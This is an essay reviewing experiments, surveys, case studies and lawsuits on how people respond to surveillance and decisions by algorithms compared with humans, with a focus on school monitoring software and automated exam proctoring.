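In the coins experiment, ChatGPT had supposedly chosen a rule but played no further part. School software also watches students, and schools sometimes treat its output as a verdict. Two research teams that compared surveillance by machines and by people seem to have reached conflicting conclusions. Schlund and Zitek (2024), in *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy*, concluded from four experiments with 1,195 people that people feel less free and resist more when watched by an algorithm than by a person. In five experiments with 3,499 people, Raveendhran and Fast found that people were more willing to accept tracking when technology alone did it.

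Only three of these nine experiments recorded participants' behavior. In the other six, people recalled an experience of surveillance or imagined a job that involved it.

### What people did

Schlund and Zitek ran an experiment over Zoom with 157 students at a university in the northeastern United States. Groups of students thought up themes for a theme park while either a research assistant or an "AI Technology Feed" supposedly monitored and evaluated them. The feed was a Zoom account the researchers created. After three minutes, every group received a message that it was not coming up with enough ideas. The students then worked alone for five minutes, listing attractions for one part of their park.

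Students with the AI watcher listed 6.1 attractions on average, and those with the human watcher listed 8.4. When the researchers invited comments on the study afterwards, 30.9% of the AI group criticized the surveillance, compared with 6.6% of the other group.

The research assistant had visited the room only briefly and had spoken to the students, whereas the AI feed had stayed throughout and sent text. Schlund and Zitek removed these differences in a second version with 117 people, in which both watchers appeared as a name without video, stayed for the whole task and sent the message in writing. The gaps were smaller but remained. People with the AI watcher listed 6.2 attractions on average, compared with 7.7 for those with a human watcher. Seven of the 60 people with the AI watcher criticized the surveillance, while none of the 57 with a human watcher did.

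Schlund and Zitek treat the shorter lists as resistance, because the stated purpose of the watching was to get more ideas. But how free people felt did not predict how many attractions they listed, and the researchers acknowledge that participants may instead have felt uneasy or had trouble concentrating. The experiments also had no unwatched group, so they cannot show whether the AI lowered output or the human watcher raised it.

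Every group received the critical message however hard it had worked, so the message was rather like a false alarm. One student complained that the AI "wasn't that accurate, I was trying to write a lot of things". People with a human watcher received the same criticism and mostly did not object.

Raveendhran and Fast let 117 undergraduates choose whether a machine or a person would monitor them. They told the students that a start-up was testing an app that tracked people taking a standardized test and gave them feedback as they worked. They said that a computer algorithm ran one version, a company analyst handled the data in the other, and both raised performance by 65%. The students expected the app to track them in the laboratory later that week, and 93 of them (79%) chose the algorithm.

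After the laboratory session, 17% of the students who thought an algorithm had tracked them mentioned worries about being judged, compared with 36% of those who thought a person had been involved. These percentages come from only 91 comments. The students had also chosen between two trackers that both promised to help them, though they could not refuse tracking. Schlund and Zitek's participants had no choice, and their watcher criticized them.

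### What people said they would accept

Raveendhran and Fast's other experiments were about imagined jobs. In one, 215 business students rated two offers that differed only in whether an algorithm or an analyst processed the data from a badge that recorded employees' social interactions. On a scale from 1 to 7, the students rated their likelihood of accepting the job at 3.5 with the algorithm and 2.7 with the analyst. In another experiment, 1,003 adults imagined working in a call center that offered employees an optional smartwatch to track their behavior. They expected to feel less judged by an algorithm than by a person, but their average rating for how judged they would feel by the algorithm was still 5.3 out of 7.

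People who would rather be tracked by an algorithm than by a person may still dislike both. In the badge and smartwatch experiments, average acceptance was below the midpoint of the scale whether an algorithm or a person did the tracking. The researchers also asked 1,063 adults to imagine a consulting job with or without badges. The situation appealed to 82% without monitoring, 47% when an algorithm did the tracking, and about 41% when a person did. Introducing tracking therefore reduced approval far more than the choice of tracker did.

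Schlund and Zitek found the opposite preference when they asked 107 adults to recall one time when AI monitored and evaluated them and one time when a person did. The participants remembered feeling less free under the AI (2.8 against 3.3 on a 7-point scale) and wanting more to resist it (3.5 against 2.9). These were real experiences, but each person's two memories may have differed in much more than whether AI or a person was watching.

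### Feedback and evaluation

Both teams explain their results by what people fear from a watcher. Raveendhran and Fast argue that people worry about what another person will think of them, citing a study in which people disclosed more to an interviewer they believed was automated. Schlund and Zitek argue that people expect an algorithm to miss the context of what they do, but overestimate how well other people understand their intentions. A student who expects software to misread an innocent glance therefore has to control every movement.

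These fears can coexist, and which one matters more might depend on the purpose of the watching. If the watcher only gives feedback, a misreading does little harm, and people may be relieved that no person is looking. When the watcher evaluates them, a misreading can lead to a lower grade or a lost job. If so, people would accept machines that advise them but resent machines that evaluate them.

Schlund and Zitek tested this with 814 adults who imagined selling products by telephone. Either an algorithm or a person would analyze a sample of their calls. The purpose was either to evaluate them or to give them feedback for their own development. Raveendhran and Fast had made a similar comparison with 1,101 employed adults who imagined wearing a badge at work. Some read that the data would be used only for their personal development, and others that the company would use it for business and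 personnel decisions. All ratings below run from 1 to 7.

| | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| **Schlund and Zitek** | | |
| Felt autonomy, evaluation | 2.49 | 2.85 |
| Felt autonomy, feedback | 3.18 | 3.03 |
| Intention to quit, evaluation | 5.20 | 4.92 |
| Intention to quit, feedback | 4.34 | 4.55 |
| **Raveendhran and Fast** | | |
| Acceptance, personnel decisions | 2.91 | 2.59 |
| Acceptance, feedback | 3.28 | 2.81 |

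Schlund and Zitek's results fit the explanation. People expected to feel less free under the algorithm when it evaluated them, but not when it gave them feedback. Their intentions to quit followed a similar pattern, but the difference under evaluation narrowly missed statistical significance.

The purpose of the monitoring can't fully reconcile the two sets of findings, because Raveendhran and Fast's participants preferred the algorithm even when the company would use the data for personnel decisions. Their preference was not significantly weaker than when the data served only as feedback. Purpose did matter in its own right, since people in both experiments preferred feedback to evaluation.

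A difference in the wording may explain more. In the telephone job, the algorithm's analysis was the evaluation. In the badge experiment, the algorithm analyzed the data but the company made the decisions, so participants could expect someone to use discretion before anything happened to them. No experiment has tested this explanation, though Raveendhran and Fast suggest that people may accept tracking by technology but object when technology makes personnel decisions on its own.

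Schools cannot always choose feedback over evaluation. Schlund and Zitek note that facial recognition that looks for unethical behavior would be hard to present as help with a person's development. They also warn that people may react badly if an institution promises feedback and then uses the data to evaluate them. Both teams collected their data before most people had used a chatbot, so views of what an algorithm can understand may have changed.

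### Human and AI judges

When an AI supervisor decides a case, it acts as a judge, and people care about whether its procedure is fair as well as about surveillance. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, compared human and AI judges in two experiments with American adults. Each participant read a story in which the decision always went against a man. In the first experiment, with 1,710 people, an arbitrator refused him a refund for a camera, or a court denied him bail or gave him the maximum sentence for manslaughter. The second, with 5,086 people, used only the bail story. The researchers described both the human and AI decision-makers as highly competent.

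People rated the procedure less fair when an algorithm decided than when a human did, by 0.47 points on a 7-point scale in the first experiment and 0.58 points in the second. Chen and colleagues call this the human-AI fairness gap. The gap was not significantly larger for the prison sentence than for the camera, though one might expect people to object more when a machine judges blame.

Some versions of the story included a hearing. When the judge was an algorithm, John explained his side to a computer, which transcribed his words and assessed his credibility and emotions. Some versions also made the decision understandable by having the judge work through a flowchart that showed how much each factor counted. In the second experiment, the hearing raised fairness ratings by 0.29 points on average, and the understandable decision raised them by 0.30.

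Both features helped human judges about as much as AI judges, so they did not narrow the gap between judges who offered the same procedure. They can offset it when only the AI judge offers them:

0.29 + 0.30 ≈ 0.58

An AI judge that holds a hearing and gives a decision people can understand should therefore seem about as fair as a human judge who does neither. A principal who listens and explains would still seem fairer than software that does the same.

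Chen and colleagues also estimated why the algorithm seemed less fair. They attribute about 29% of the gap to doubts about its accuracy, 27% to doubts that it had considered all the facts, 12% to doubts that it understood John's perspective, and only 2% to a belief that John had less opportunity to voice his arguments. If this is right, the objection to AI judges could fade as people come to think of them as accurate. These estimates come from a mediation analysis like Posch's and depend on the same strong assumption.

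Participants rated how a stranger was treated and did not have to decide whether to obey a ruling. Tyler's theory predicts less compliance with a judge who seems unfair, but with the invented values used earlier, a gap of 0.58 would lower compliance by only about 0.12 points. These results are therefore compatible with the equal compliance in the coins experiment.

### Shared decisions and reasons

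Schools often combine software with human review, an arrangement Chen and colleagues did not study. In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 American online workers about four ways of dividing work between officials and an algorithm. They used stories about predicting crime, admitting students to a school and placing refugees. Participants rated the procedure without learning how any case ended.

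| Who decides | Average fairness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| An official who always does a separate analysis and also sees the algorithm's | 5.20 |
| An official without an algorithm | 4.89 |
| An official who usually relies on the algorithm alone | 4.84 |
| The algorithm, with no human override | 4.64 |

People rated the algorithm alone least fair, though still above the midpoint of the scale. They liked it best as a second opinion. An official who usually just followed the algorithm seemed about as fair as one who did all the work, since the difference between their ratings could easily be chance. People may care more about whether someone can step in than about how often anyone does. If students think the same way, a school could seem more legitimate by having a reviewer, even one who seldom overrules the software.

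Participants expected the combination with full human analysis to be the most accurate, which explains part of its lead. Doubts about accuracy did not explain their dislike of the algorithm deciding alone, which conflicts with Chen and colleagues' estimate. Neither team randomly varied how accurate people believed the judge to be, so the disagreement is unresolved.

In a later Max Planck study, *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (2024), Henning and Langenbach looked at the reasons given for decisions. They showed 4,250 people in Germany official letters about a refugee's request to move, a place in daycare and admission to a master's program in psychology. Each letter was either signed by an official or stated that the decision was fully automated. Some letters gave no reason, some said only that the authority had followed the applicable regulations, and some stated the general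 criteria. Others explained the individual case. For example, a mother might learn that the daycare centers she had chosen were full, or that she could have had a place if she had considered centers farther away.

Both kinds of individual explanation raised fairness ratings, more so for automated decisions than for human ones. Across the three stories, the fairness gap between human and automated decisions was at least 0.47 points with no reasons or only general ones, and about 0.2 with individual explanations. In the university admissions story it fell to 0.06 or 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. Explanations did better here than in Chen and colleagues' study, perhaps because these letters told applicants why they had received their decision, whereas the flowchart only let John work it out.

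When an official decided on university admission, simply saying that the decision followed regulations raised fairness ratings about as much as an individual explanation did. Stating the actual criteria had no significant effect. People can therefore see a decision as fairer without learning anything about it, which is a reason not to treat perceived fairness as proof of rightful legitimacy.

### Decisions about real students

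The people in these experiments judged imagined cases, but Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied students who received a decision about themselves. At a Catholic university in Germany, 329 students in 39 courses ranked the topics they wanted for presentations or projects. Some courses were told that the lecturer would allocate the topics, and others that an AI would do it without the lecturer's input. The same algorithm allocated the topics in every course, so lecturers who claimed to do it themselves took a break of two or three minutes to keep up the pretense.

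Students who thought an AI had decided rated the fairness of the allocation at 3.78 or 3.66 on a 5-point scale, depending on whether the lecturer had also told them that the process was fair. The corresponding ratings from students who thought a lecturer had decided were 3.79 and 3.77. Esch and colleagues used a Bayesian analysis, which can provide evidence that there is no difference. For fairness, the data were about five times as likely if the supposed decision-maker made no difference as if it did. The analysis also favored no difference in trust, satisfaction and outrage. Telling students that the process was fair did not improve their responses either.

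Students' ratings were strongly related to how much they liked their topic. The researchers did not randomly vary this, so annoyance with the procedure may have led some students to rate their topic less favorably. Still, the result fits the common-sense view that people have little reason to question who decided a grade or punishment when the outcome is good for them.

Assigning presentation topics is a mild test, because nobody faced an accusation and an algorithm can plainly match students to the topics they prefer. The other education studies that Esch and colleagues review had mixed results. Marcinkowski and colleagues found that students considered algorithmic university admissions fairer than a human committee, while Jones-Jang and colleagues found that students tended to rate professors as fairer graders than AI. None of these comparisons involved discipline, where a machine's mistake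 can mark a student as dishonest.

Esch and colleagues measured attitudes, so even this field experiment does not show whether students behave differently toward an AI than toward a lecturer. But it suggests that a label alone changes little when the stakes are low and the outcome is acceptable.

### Trust around the machine

Paid online workers often have long experience of algorithmic supervision. *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden, 2025) reports a three-round survey of 435 such workers in Europe. Those who perceived more algorithmic surveillance had less trust, felt less fairly treated and worried more about privacy. These attitudes predicted whether they intended to comply with the surveillance, alter it or resist it.

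Van Zoonen and colleagues focused on decontextualization, the sense that an algorithm judges behavior without considering its circumstances. Among workers who felt this strongly, surveillance was more strongly linked to low trust and fairness, which supports Schlund and Zitek's explanation of why people dislike algorithmic watchers. Surveillance was less strongly linked to privacy concerns among these workers, perhaps because data without context seems to reveal less about a person.

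The survey did not randomly assign workers to more or less surveillance, measured their intentions, not their behavior, and included no comparison with human supervisors. It is better evidence about differences among people managed by algorithms than about what would change if a person took over.

In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Nagashima, Siegrist and colleagues (2026) asked 16 school students and 15 teachers in Germany to react to storyboards of possible classroom situations. The storyboards dealt with how much control students and an AI system should each have over matters such as choosing tasks, getting help and sharing data. Students and teachers differed in how much they trusted AI and in their views on the social and emotional side of learning with it.

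How participants wanted to deal with the AI depended largely on teacher-student relationships unrelated to the software. The researchers' review of earlier work suggests why this may matter more in schools than in universities. School students' trust in a teacher comes from daily contact and feeling that the teacher cares about them, while university students rely more on a lecturer's expertise.

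Teachers and students can also want different things from the same system. In earlier studies that Nagashima and colleagues describe, teachers wanted alerts about how students were doing and more control over who worked together, while students wanted to choose their own partners. Whether a student sees such an alert as help or as spying may depend on how much the student trusts the teacher. This interpretation is plausible, but it is based on 31 people's reactions to imagined scenes, and the experiments comparing human and machine watchers did not vary how much participants trusted the person or institution behind the machine.

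## What does monitoring software do to students' speech and trust?

American high school students live with monitoring software for years, whereas most people in the experiments on machine watchers imagined a job or spent a few minutes under an AI's supervision. The most recent national surveys of these students come from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on technology policy and civil liberties. For the 2024–25 school year, CDT questioned 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, 1,018 parents and 806 teachers. According to CDT's *Hand in Hand*, 89% of the teachers and 87% of the students said their school monitored students' online activity, but only half of the parents said so.

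At monitored schools, 29% of teachers said the monitoring covered students' personal devices and 39% said it continued outside school hours. Students commonly got into trouble, heard from the police or had their sexual orientation or gender identity revealed because of monitoring, though no more often than the year before. CDT has pressed Congress to limit monitoring, so it is not neutral, but it publishes its questions and sample sizes.

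### Holding back

The best figures on whether students hold back online are older. CDT (2022) surveyed 400 students, and 348 said their school used monitoring. Of those 348, 48% agreed that they do not share their true thoughts or ideas because they know that what they do online may be monitored, and 78% agreed that they are more careful about what they search for. The figures a year earlier were 58% and 80%.

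The 48% comes from 348 students, so chance alone could make it about five points too high or too low. Figures for smaller groups are less certain. For example, 60% of students with learning differences said they held back, but that figure is based on only 92 students.

The two statements also measure different things. A student who is more careful about searches may just have stopped looking for games or pornography on a school laptop, which is compliance. Not sharing true thoughts is closer to a chilling effect, although some of the thoughts students withheld may have been insults.

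A chilling effect can arise even if the software rarely flags anyone. Suppose a student wants to email a friend about feeling low, which breaks no rule. She values sending the email at 2 and expects a flag to do her 50 worth of harm through embarrassment and trouble at home. She will keep quiet if she believes the chance of a flag is above 4%, even if the true chance is one in a thousand. Students seldom know which words the software looks for, so they can't judge the chance or find a safe way to phrase things, and cautious ones may avoid whole subjects. News of one arrest can raise everyone's estimate. Deterrence also depends on how likely students think a flag is, so a school that makes them more afraid to send threats may also make them more afraid to send lawful messages that resemble threats.

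The survey can't show how much monitoring contributes to students holding back, because only 52 of the 400 students did not report monitoring at their school, too few for a useful comparison. Students also hold back online because of classmates, parents and technology companies. If 40% of unmonitored students said they don't share their true thoughts online, monitoring would account for only 8 of the 48 points. CDT asked students to identify the cause themselves, which people are not always good at. The share of students holding back also fell by ten points in a year when the share of teachers reporting monitoring rose from 84% to 89%, though students may have been getting used to being monitored.

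### Measuring silence

Evidence about behavior would be stronger. A district could count searches about depression, sexuality or pregnancy, and searches about ordinary schoolwork, without names, before and after students learn that monitoring has begun. If only the sensitive searches fell, fear of being watched would be the likely reason. Researchers could also compare districts that introduced the software in different years, as was done with Romanian counties and exam cameras. But a fall in searches on school accounts might only mean that students had switched to their own phones, so researchers would also need to count visits to counselors or ask students about searches elsewhere.

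Researchers could run an experiment without monitoring anyone new by randomly choosing which classes at a monitored school get a plain reminder that software scans their accounts. They could then ask all the classes to write about a sensitive subject on those accounts. Any difference would show the effect of thinking about the monitoring, but not the effect of having lived with it for years.

The closest existing experiments did not test this. Schlund and Zitek asked participants to suggest a theme park ride, which few people are afraid to do, and the 1975 experiment with a television camera did not measure what children were willing to say.

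### Discipline and help

In 2022 CDT also asked 897 teachers at monitored schools what the monitoring had led to. About 78% said the software had flagged students for violating disciplinary policy, and 54% said it had led the school to refer students to a counselor, therapist or social worker. CDT's *Hidden Harms* presents this gap as evidence that monitoring introduced for safety ends up being used for discipline.

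These percentages count teachers who knew of at least one case, not students. A school with a hundred detentions and one referral could look the same in these figures as a school with one of each. Teachers may also be more likely to hear about detentions than confidential referrals. Because more students break rules than have a mental health crisis, software that looks for both would lead to more discipline than referrals, even at a school that bought it for safety.

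The purposes teachers reported are better evidence for CDT's argument. In 2022, 70% said their school used monitoring to find violations of disciplinary policy, compared with 47% who mentioned mental health crises and 45% who mentioned urgent threats to others. In CDT's *Off Task* (2023), the figure for mental health crises had risen to 52% and the figure for urgent threats to 57%.

Parents and students accept monitoring for safety, but CDT's own figures show that they accept it for discipline almost as often. These are the shares who were very or somewhat comfortable with each purpose in 2022:

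| Purpose of the monitoring | Students | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping urgent threats to others | 78% | 79% |
| Spotting destructive or illegal behavior in advance | 70% | 79% |
| Finding breaches of nonacademic rules, such as bullying | 69% | 78% |
| Finding a possible mental health crisis | 66% | 73% |
| Finding breaches of academic rules, such as cheating | 65% | 76% |
| Identifying LGBTQ+ students | 22% | 33% |

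Students were about as comfortable with monitoring for cheating as with monitoring for signs of suicide risk. The hours of monitoring made a much bigger difference. Among students asked about school-provided devices, 71% were comfortable with monitoring during school hours and 30% with monitoring all the time. Also, 68% of students were comfortable with school counselors reviewing alerts, but only 35% with staff of the software company doing so.

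Parents were warier of algorithms that decide punishments. CDT's *Out of Step* (2025) surveyed 1,028 parents in the summer of 2024 about algorithms that make decisions without individual human input. Given the choice, 57% would opt their child out of an algorithm that determines disciplinary measures, the highest figure for any use on the list. For an algorithm used for student safety, 42% would opt out and 45% would not. Many parents therefore seem to accept software that looks for rule-breaking but want a person to decide the punishment.

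### Fairness, comfort and evasion

In its 2023 survey, CDT asked 849 students at monitored schools whether their school responds to monitoring alerts "in a fair and consistent way". Half agreed, 17% disagreed, and the rest were neutral or unsure. Only 36% of LGBTQ+ students agreed, compared with 55% of other students. Among teachers, 68% agreed. The question covers only part of procedural justice, because a school can be consistent without giving students a hearing.

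In the same survey, 41% of students said they used workarounds to avoid monitoring or reach blocked content. This could suggest that many students neither fear the system nor feel bound by it, but some have a good reason for getting around it. In 2024, 68% of students at schools that block content said the blocking had kept them from something they needed for an assignment.

The share of students who were very or somewhat comfortable with monitoring fell from 63% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and 49% in 2024. The drop from 2023 to 2024 is small enough to be chance, but the earlier one is not. The share who were concerned about the privacy and security of their school data also fell between 2023 and 2024, from 62% to 50%, so students' discomfort with monitoring doesn't seem to be mainly a worry about leaks.

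In 2024, 20% of 1,129 students at monitored schools said that police had contacted them or another student because of the monitoring, down from 26% a year earlier. The figure gives some idea of how many students have heard of such a case, and hearing of one may be what makes them cautious. It doesn't measure a student's own risk, because if everyone in a school of 1,000 hears about one arrest, all 1,000 can truthfully say yes.

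### After an alert

CDT's *Beyond the Screen* reports on interviews with 20 parents whose children had faced consequences from monitoring. In CDT's (2023) summary of the study, one parent says their 12th grader felt humiliated and angry and told them, "now I'm afraid to talk [or] type anything in". According to the education news site K-12 Dive, another parent's child talked less in class and often avoided online schoolwork after an incident. Some school staff, alerted that students were off task, had shared the students' private messages with the whole class.

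These families were chosen because something had gone wrong, so the interviews can't show how common such experiences are. They do show one way monitoring can damage trust. The 12th grader's parent says he went quiet after the school confronted him, and he may have paid little attention to the software before that. In the cases where staff shared messages, they chose to embarrass the student with material the software supplied.

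### A school that softened its software

Selwyn and Cumbo (2024), in *We’ve Tried to Keep the Beast on a Leash*, describe a calmer arrangement at "Brookdale", their pseudonym for a Catholic high school in Melbourne with about 1,400 students. They visited more than 50 times over three years, watched lessons and staff training, and interviewed teachers and 50 students. The school had bought a program, which they call by the pseudonym Study-Screen, that tracks what students do on their laptops and rates whether they are working. The teacher sees each student marked green, orange or red, along with a "distractibility index".

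School leaders played down the company's claims. They told staff that the program was meant to start conversations with students, not to punish them, and promised not to use its data to judge teachers. The head of data called it "a blunt instrument". Teachers could use it as much or as little as they liked, and many ignored it. Some projected the color ratings onto the whiteboard, while others asked a student a question when the program rated them red.

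Most students accepted this with mild annoyance. "If you're meant to do your work, do your work," one group said. They were used to blocked websites and assumed that the school could already see their search history. They noticed when a teacher was busy on a laptop and unlikely to be checking, and they used other devices during remote lessons. A teacher known as Mr. Jones told his remote class that he would be watching them on Study-Screen. "I don't know if he did," a student said. According to the paper, a group of ninth-year students compared the program to a speed camera, which slows drivers down because they know it is there.

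The evidence from Brookdale supports both explanations of compliance. Students thought it was part of a school's job to keep them on task, which is a form of perceived legitimacy, and they also behaved better when they thought someone might be looking. Their acceptance may have included some resignation, since they had no way to refuse. The stakes were also lower than with a program like Gaggle, because a student misjudged through Study-Screen might have to answer an awkward question in class but would be unlikely to have to deal with the police.

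School leaders had said that they monitored only lessons and not what students did at home. But when the pandemic sent classes home again, the company offered a feature for supervising tests at home, and the school turned on off-site monitoring. The company refused to explain how its AI reached its ratings, because that was commercial information, and it kept the detailed data. When the researchers asked who owned the data, the head of learning admitted that the school had never asked.

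### Does the software protect students?

The argument for monitoring is strong if it saves lives. When a nighttime alert leads a counselor to a suicidal student, the counselor may well believe that the software saved that student, and may be right. In CDT's 2022 survey, a third of students at monitored schools said that an adult had contacted them or someone they knew over mental health concerns raised by monitoring. Most teachers thought their schools handled alerts effectively, both during school hours (77%) and at other times (60%).

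None of this shows how many students would have come to harm without the software. Friends, parents or teachers might have noticed some of them anyway, and a contact may or may not have helped. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* finds little evidence that the software works. It cites RAND researchers who reviewed the literature, conducted interviews and raised concerns about privacy, biased algorithms, the difficulty of opting out and police involvement. No controlled test of the software seems to have appeared since.

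Suicide is rare enough to make such a test difficult. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 students die by suicide each year and that the software prevents one in five of those deaths. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to follow about 3.5 million monitored students and 3.5 million unmonitored students for a year. They would do better to study more common outcomes, such as suicide attempts, emergency hospital visits or the time before a student in distress gets help.

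A chilling effect would also reduce the protection, because the software can detect distress only in what students still write or search for on monitored accounts. Suppose 40 of every 100 students in distress would mention it there, and the software flags half of them, or 20. If monitoring makes 15 of the 40 keep quiet, the software finds only about 12, and those 15 have also lost a way to reach a friend or teacher. In 2022 two-thirds of teachers thought that monitored students were less likely to visit websites that might help them. This was a guess, but if the teachers are right, a count of alerts would overstate how much the software helps.

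### Student journalists against their district

Hurkadli and Stewart (2026) argue in *As surveillance grows, student privacy protections lag* that legal protections for students' privacy have not kept up with the spread of surveillance in schools. Students have begun to ask courts to set limits. In Lawrence, Kansas, where Gaggle removed photography students' work, student journalists had a particular reason to object, because reporters can't keep their promises to sources if software scans their notes.

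Editors of The Budget, Lawrence High School's newspaper, negotiated with administrators for months. According to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026), administrators agreed to exempt student journalists from the scanning, but the students allege that the district never honored the exemption. In August 2025, nine current and former students of the city's two high schools sued the district, arguing that it violated the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press and the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches.

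The district then switched to ManagedMethods without a public announcement. Student journalists wanted to know when and why, and in October they requested contracts and internal messages under the Kansas Open Records Act. The district said the requests could involve about 10,000 documents and cost almost $13,000 to process. In April 2026, Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that the district had broken the law by failing to respond properly in time (Lawrence Journal-World, *Federal judge finds Lawrence school district violated open records law*, 2026).

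In June the judge found that the district had not acted in good faith. On July 27 she ordered it to pay $112,425 in attorney fees and $1,055 in costs, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district has to pay student plaintiffs $113,000 in attorney fees* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute has brought a similar case over another district's monitoring records. In January it filed *Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), asking the court to decide the case without a trial.

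The award in Lawrence penalizes the district for its secrecy about the software and does not settle whether the scanning was lawful. The district says it needs monitoring software to keep students safe and to comply with laws such as the Children's Internet Protection Act. That act requires schools to monitor students' online activity, according to K-12 Dive, but CDT wants Congress to clarify that it does not require broad and constant surveillance.

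Judge Vratil also narrowed the main case in April. She dismissed the claims against the school board and removed two school administrators from the suit. She ruled that students who had already graduated could not ask the court to stop the monitoring, because it no longer affected them. That ruling is a serious obstacle for students, who may leave school before a court decides their case. As of late September 2026, a jury trial was due in January 2027, 17 months after the students sued.

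### Punishment for a deleted joke

*Merrill v. Marana Unified School District* concerns words a student never sent. According to *Public Schools’ Eye of Sauron* (Dunn, 2026), the Arizona district uses Gaggle, GoGuardian and Securly to monitor students' online activity on and off campus. The district warns students that it scans all their email and may discipline them for objectionable messages.

A high school student, called N. M. in court papers, asked his mother what to do about a bad grade in English. She suggested discussing it with the teacher, so he began an email on his school Chromebook. While drafting it, he typed and deleted several jokes. The last one, which he read aloud to his mother, threatened to shoot up the school unless he got a better grade. He neither sent nor saved it. Within an hour, the principal phoned his mother to say that the school's technology had detected a threat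 by her son. She explained that it was a joke, and he had a clean disciplinary record, but the school suspended him. The family's appeals failed, and they sued. As of early September 2026, the case was before a state trial court.

Dunn thinks N. M. has a strong case because the Supreme Court held in *Mahanoy v. B. L.* (2021) that schools have very limited authority over what students say off campus. The Court reasoned that parents are normally responsible for students off campus, and that a school with power over speech in both places would control everything a student says. It added that schools have an interest in students learning to use their freedom of speech.

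The decision left schools some authority off campus, and the district could argue that an apparent threat to shoot people is the clearest case for using it. A principal who sees such a message can't know at first that it is a joke, and would face severe criticism for ignoring a real threat. That is a good reason to phone the family at once, but a weaker reason to suspend the student after his mother has explained and the school has had time to check.

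The suspension also weakens deterrence. A school wants a student who types something stupid to reconsider and delete it, as N. M. did. If deleting a joke brings the same penalty as sending it, a student who has already typed one gains nothing by deleting it. The only safe choice is not to type it at all, and a student who learned that might also stop drafting honest complaints about a grade.

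## Why have students resisted automated proctoring and cheating detection?

The students in Lawrence and Marana each challenged a single school district. In 2020, university students protested in much larger numbers against automated proctoring, which spread quickly after the pandemic closed exam halls. More than 60,000 students in the United States signed petitions asking their colleges to stop using it, according to EdSurge's *Pushback Is Growing Against Automated Proctoring Services But So Is Their Use* (2020). Colleges kept buying it. In a poll that year, more than half of higher education institutions said they used remote proctoring, and another 23% were planning or considering it.

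In a typical exam of this kind, the student installs a program or browser extension, holds an identity card up to the webcam and uses the camera to show the room. The software blocks other websites and records the student. It flags moments when, for example, it detects no face, a second face or talking. The instructor receives the flags and the video and decides what to do.

### The protests of 2020

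Zhang (2020) collected dozens of petitions for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights organization, in *Students Are Pushing Back Against Proctoring Surveillance Apps*. The largest came from the City University of New York (CUNY), where Aharon Grama, a Brooklyn College student, gathered over 28,000 signatures, according to The Vanguard's *BC Student Gov Petitions to Protect Student Privacy*. CUNY decided that staff could not require students to take part in online proctoring. The University of London moved away from its proctoring company after students petitioned.

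Students raised privacy concerns in almost every petition. Those at California State University, Fullerton, called it "creepy and unacceptable" to film them in their own homes. At Florida International University, students objected that the company Honorlock could keep recordings for up to a year, and sometimes two, and that the exams put anyone without a quiet room at a disadvantage. Students at Miami University complained that the program Proctorio flagged people for looking away from the screen, which counts against those with attention problems, and that it had trouble recognizing black or brown faces.

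The companies replied that their software only flags possible cheating and that professors can review each case, as Inside Higher Ed reported in 2021. In September 2020, Proctorio sued Ian Linkletter, an educational technology specialist at the University of British Columbia, for sharing its faculty training videos on Twitter. Vice's *Students Are Rebelling Against Eye Tracking Exam Surveillance Tools* described a student critic who was waiting to see whether the company would take legal action against him too. Students who saw a company threaten its critics had less reason to trust its motives, and trustworthy motives are part of procedural justice.

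Some universities withdrew the software. In January 2021 the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign said it would not renew its emergency contract with Proctorio, citing "significant accessibility concerns" along with privacy, data security and equity. More than 1,000 students had signed a petition against the program. They accepted the need for academic integrity but suggested supervision over Zoom, projects or harder take-home exams instead.

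Illinois kept another remote proctoring company, ProctorU, for some online degrees and looked into tools for longer-term use. A faculty panel at the University of Texas at Austin went further and advised against AI proctoring, citing its psychological toll on students and its cost, according to College of San Mateo's *Proctorio to share with Academic Senate and colleagues*.

The students' objections fall into four groups, each of which challenges a different part of the university's claim to supervise them legitimately.

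| Objection | What it denies |
|---|---|
| Intrusion into the home | That the university's authority extends to a student's bedroom |
| Error | That the flags are a sound basis for judging anyone |
| Unequal error | That the procedure is neutral |
| No say and no appeal | That students have consented or will get a hearing |

A more accurate program would address the objection about error, but it would not give a university any more right to look into students' bedrooms. Students could also vote for a program that turned out to be badly biased.

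### What proctored students thought

People who write petitions are usually angrier than those who don't. Balash, Kim and colleagues (2021) came closer to ordinary opinion in *Examining the Examiners*, a survey of 102 people in the United States who had taken at least one online proctored exam. They recruited participants through Reddit and the paid-survey site Prolific at the end of 2020. Ninety-nine participants said they had been required to take an online proctored exam.

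| Statement | Participants who agreed, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| Online proctoring is too privacy-invasive | 53 |
| I am concerned about sharing information with proctoring companies | 62 |
| It is a good solution for monitoring remote exams | 51 |
| It makes me less likely to cheat | 65 |
| I could still cheat if I wanted to | 61 |

Overall, 46 participants were comfortable with the monitoring and 38 were uncomfortable. With a sample this small, chance alone could move any of these figures by about ten percentage points, and volunteers from two websites do not represent all students. Still, opinion appears much more divided in the survey than in the reviews students left for the software. Balash and colleagues analyzed 613 reviews of proctoring extensions for the Chrome browser and found that 83% were negative.

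The students who accepted proctoring gave reasons that fit Tyler's account of legitimacy. When asked about benefits, 43 participants mentioned preventing cheating, and one said this let teachers grade students' abilities accurately. Another understood "giving up some privacy to ensure integrity of exam results" during a pandemic. One participant, who already trusted the school, felt the software was "a safe place to share information" because the school required it.

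Balash and colleagues suggest that students' trust, together with the institution's power over them, may discourage opposition. Trust and power are hard to tell apart in a survey, because a student who cannot refuse a proctored exam may find it easier to believe it is harmless.

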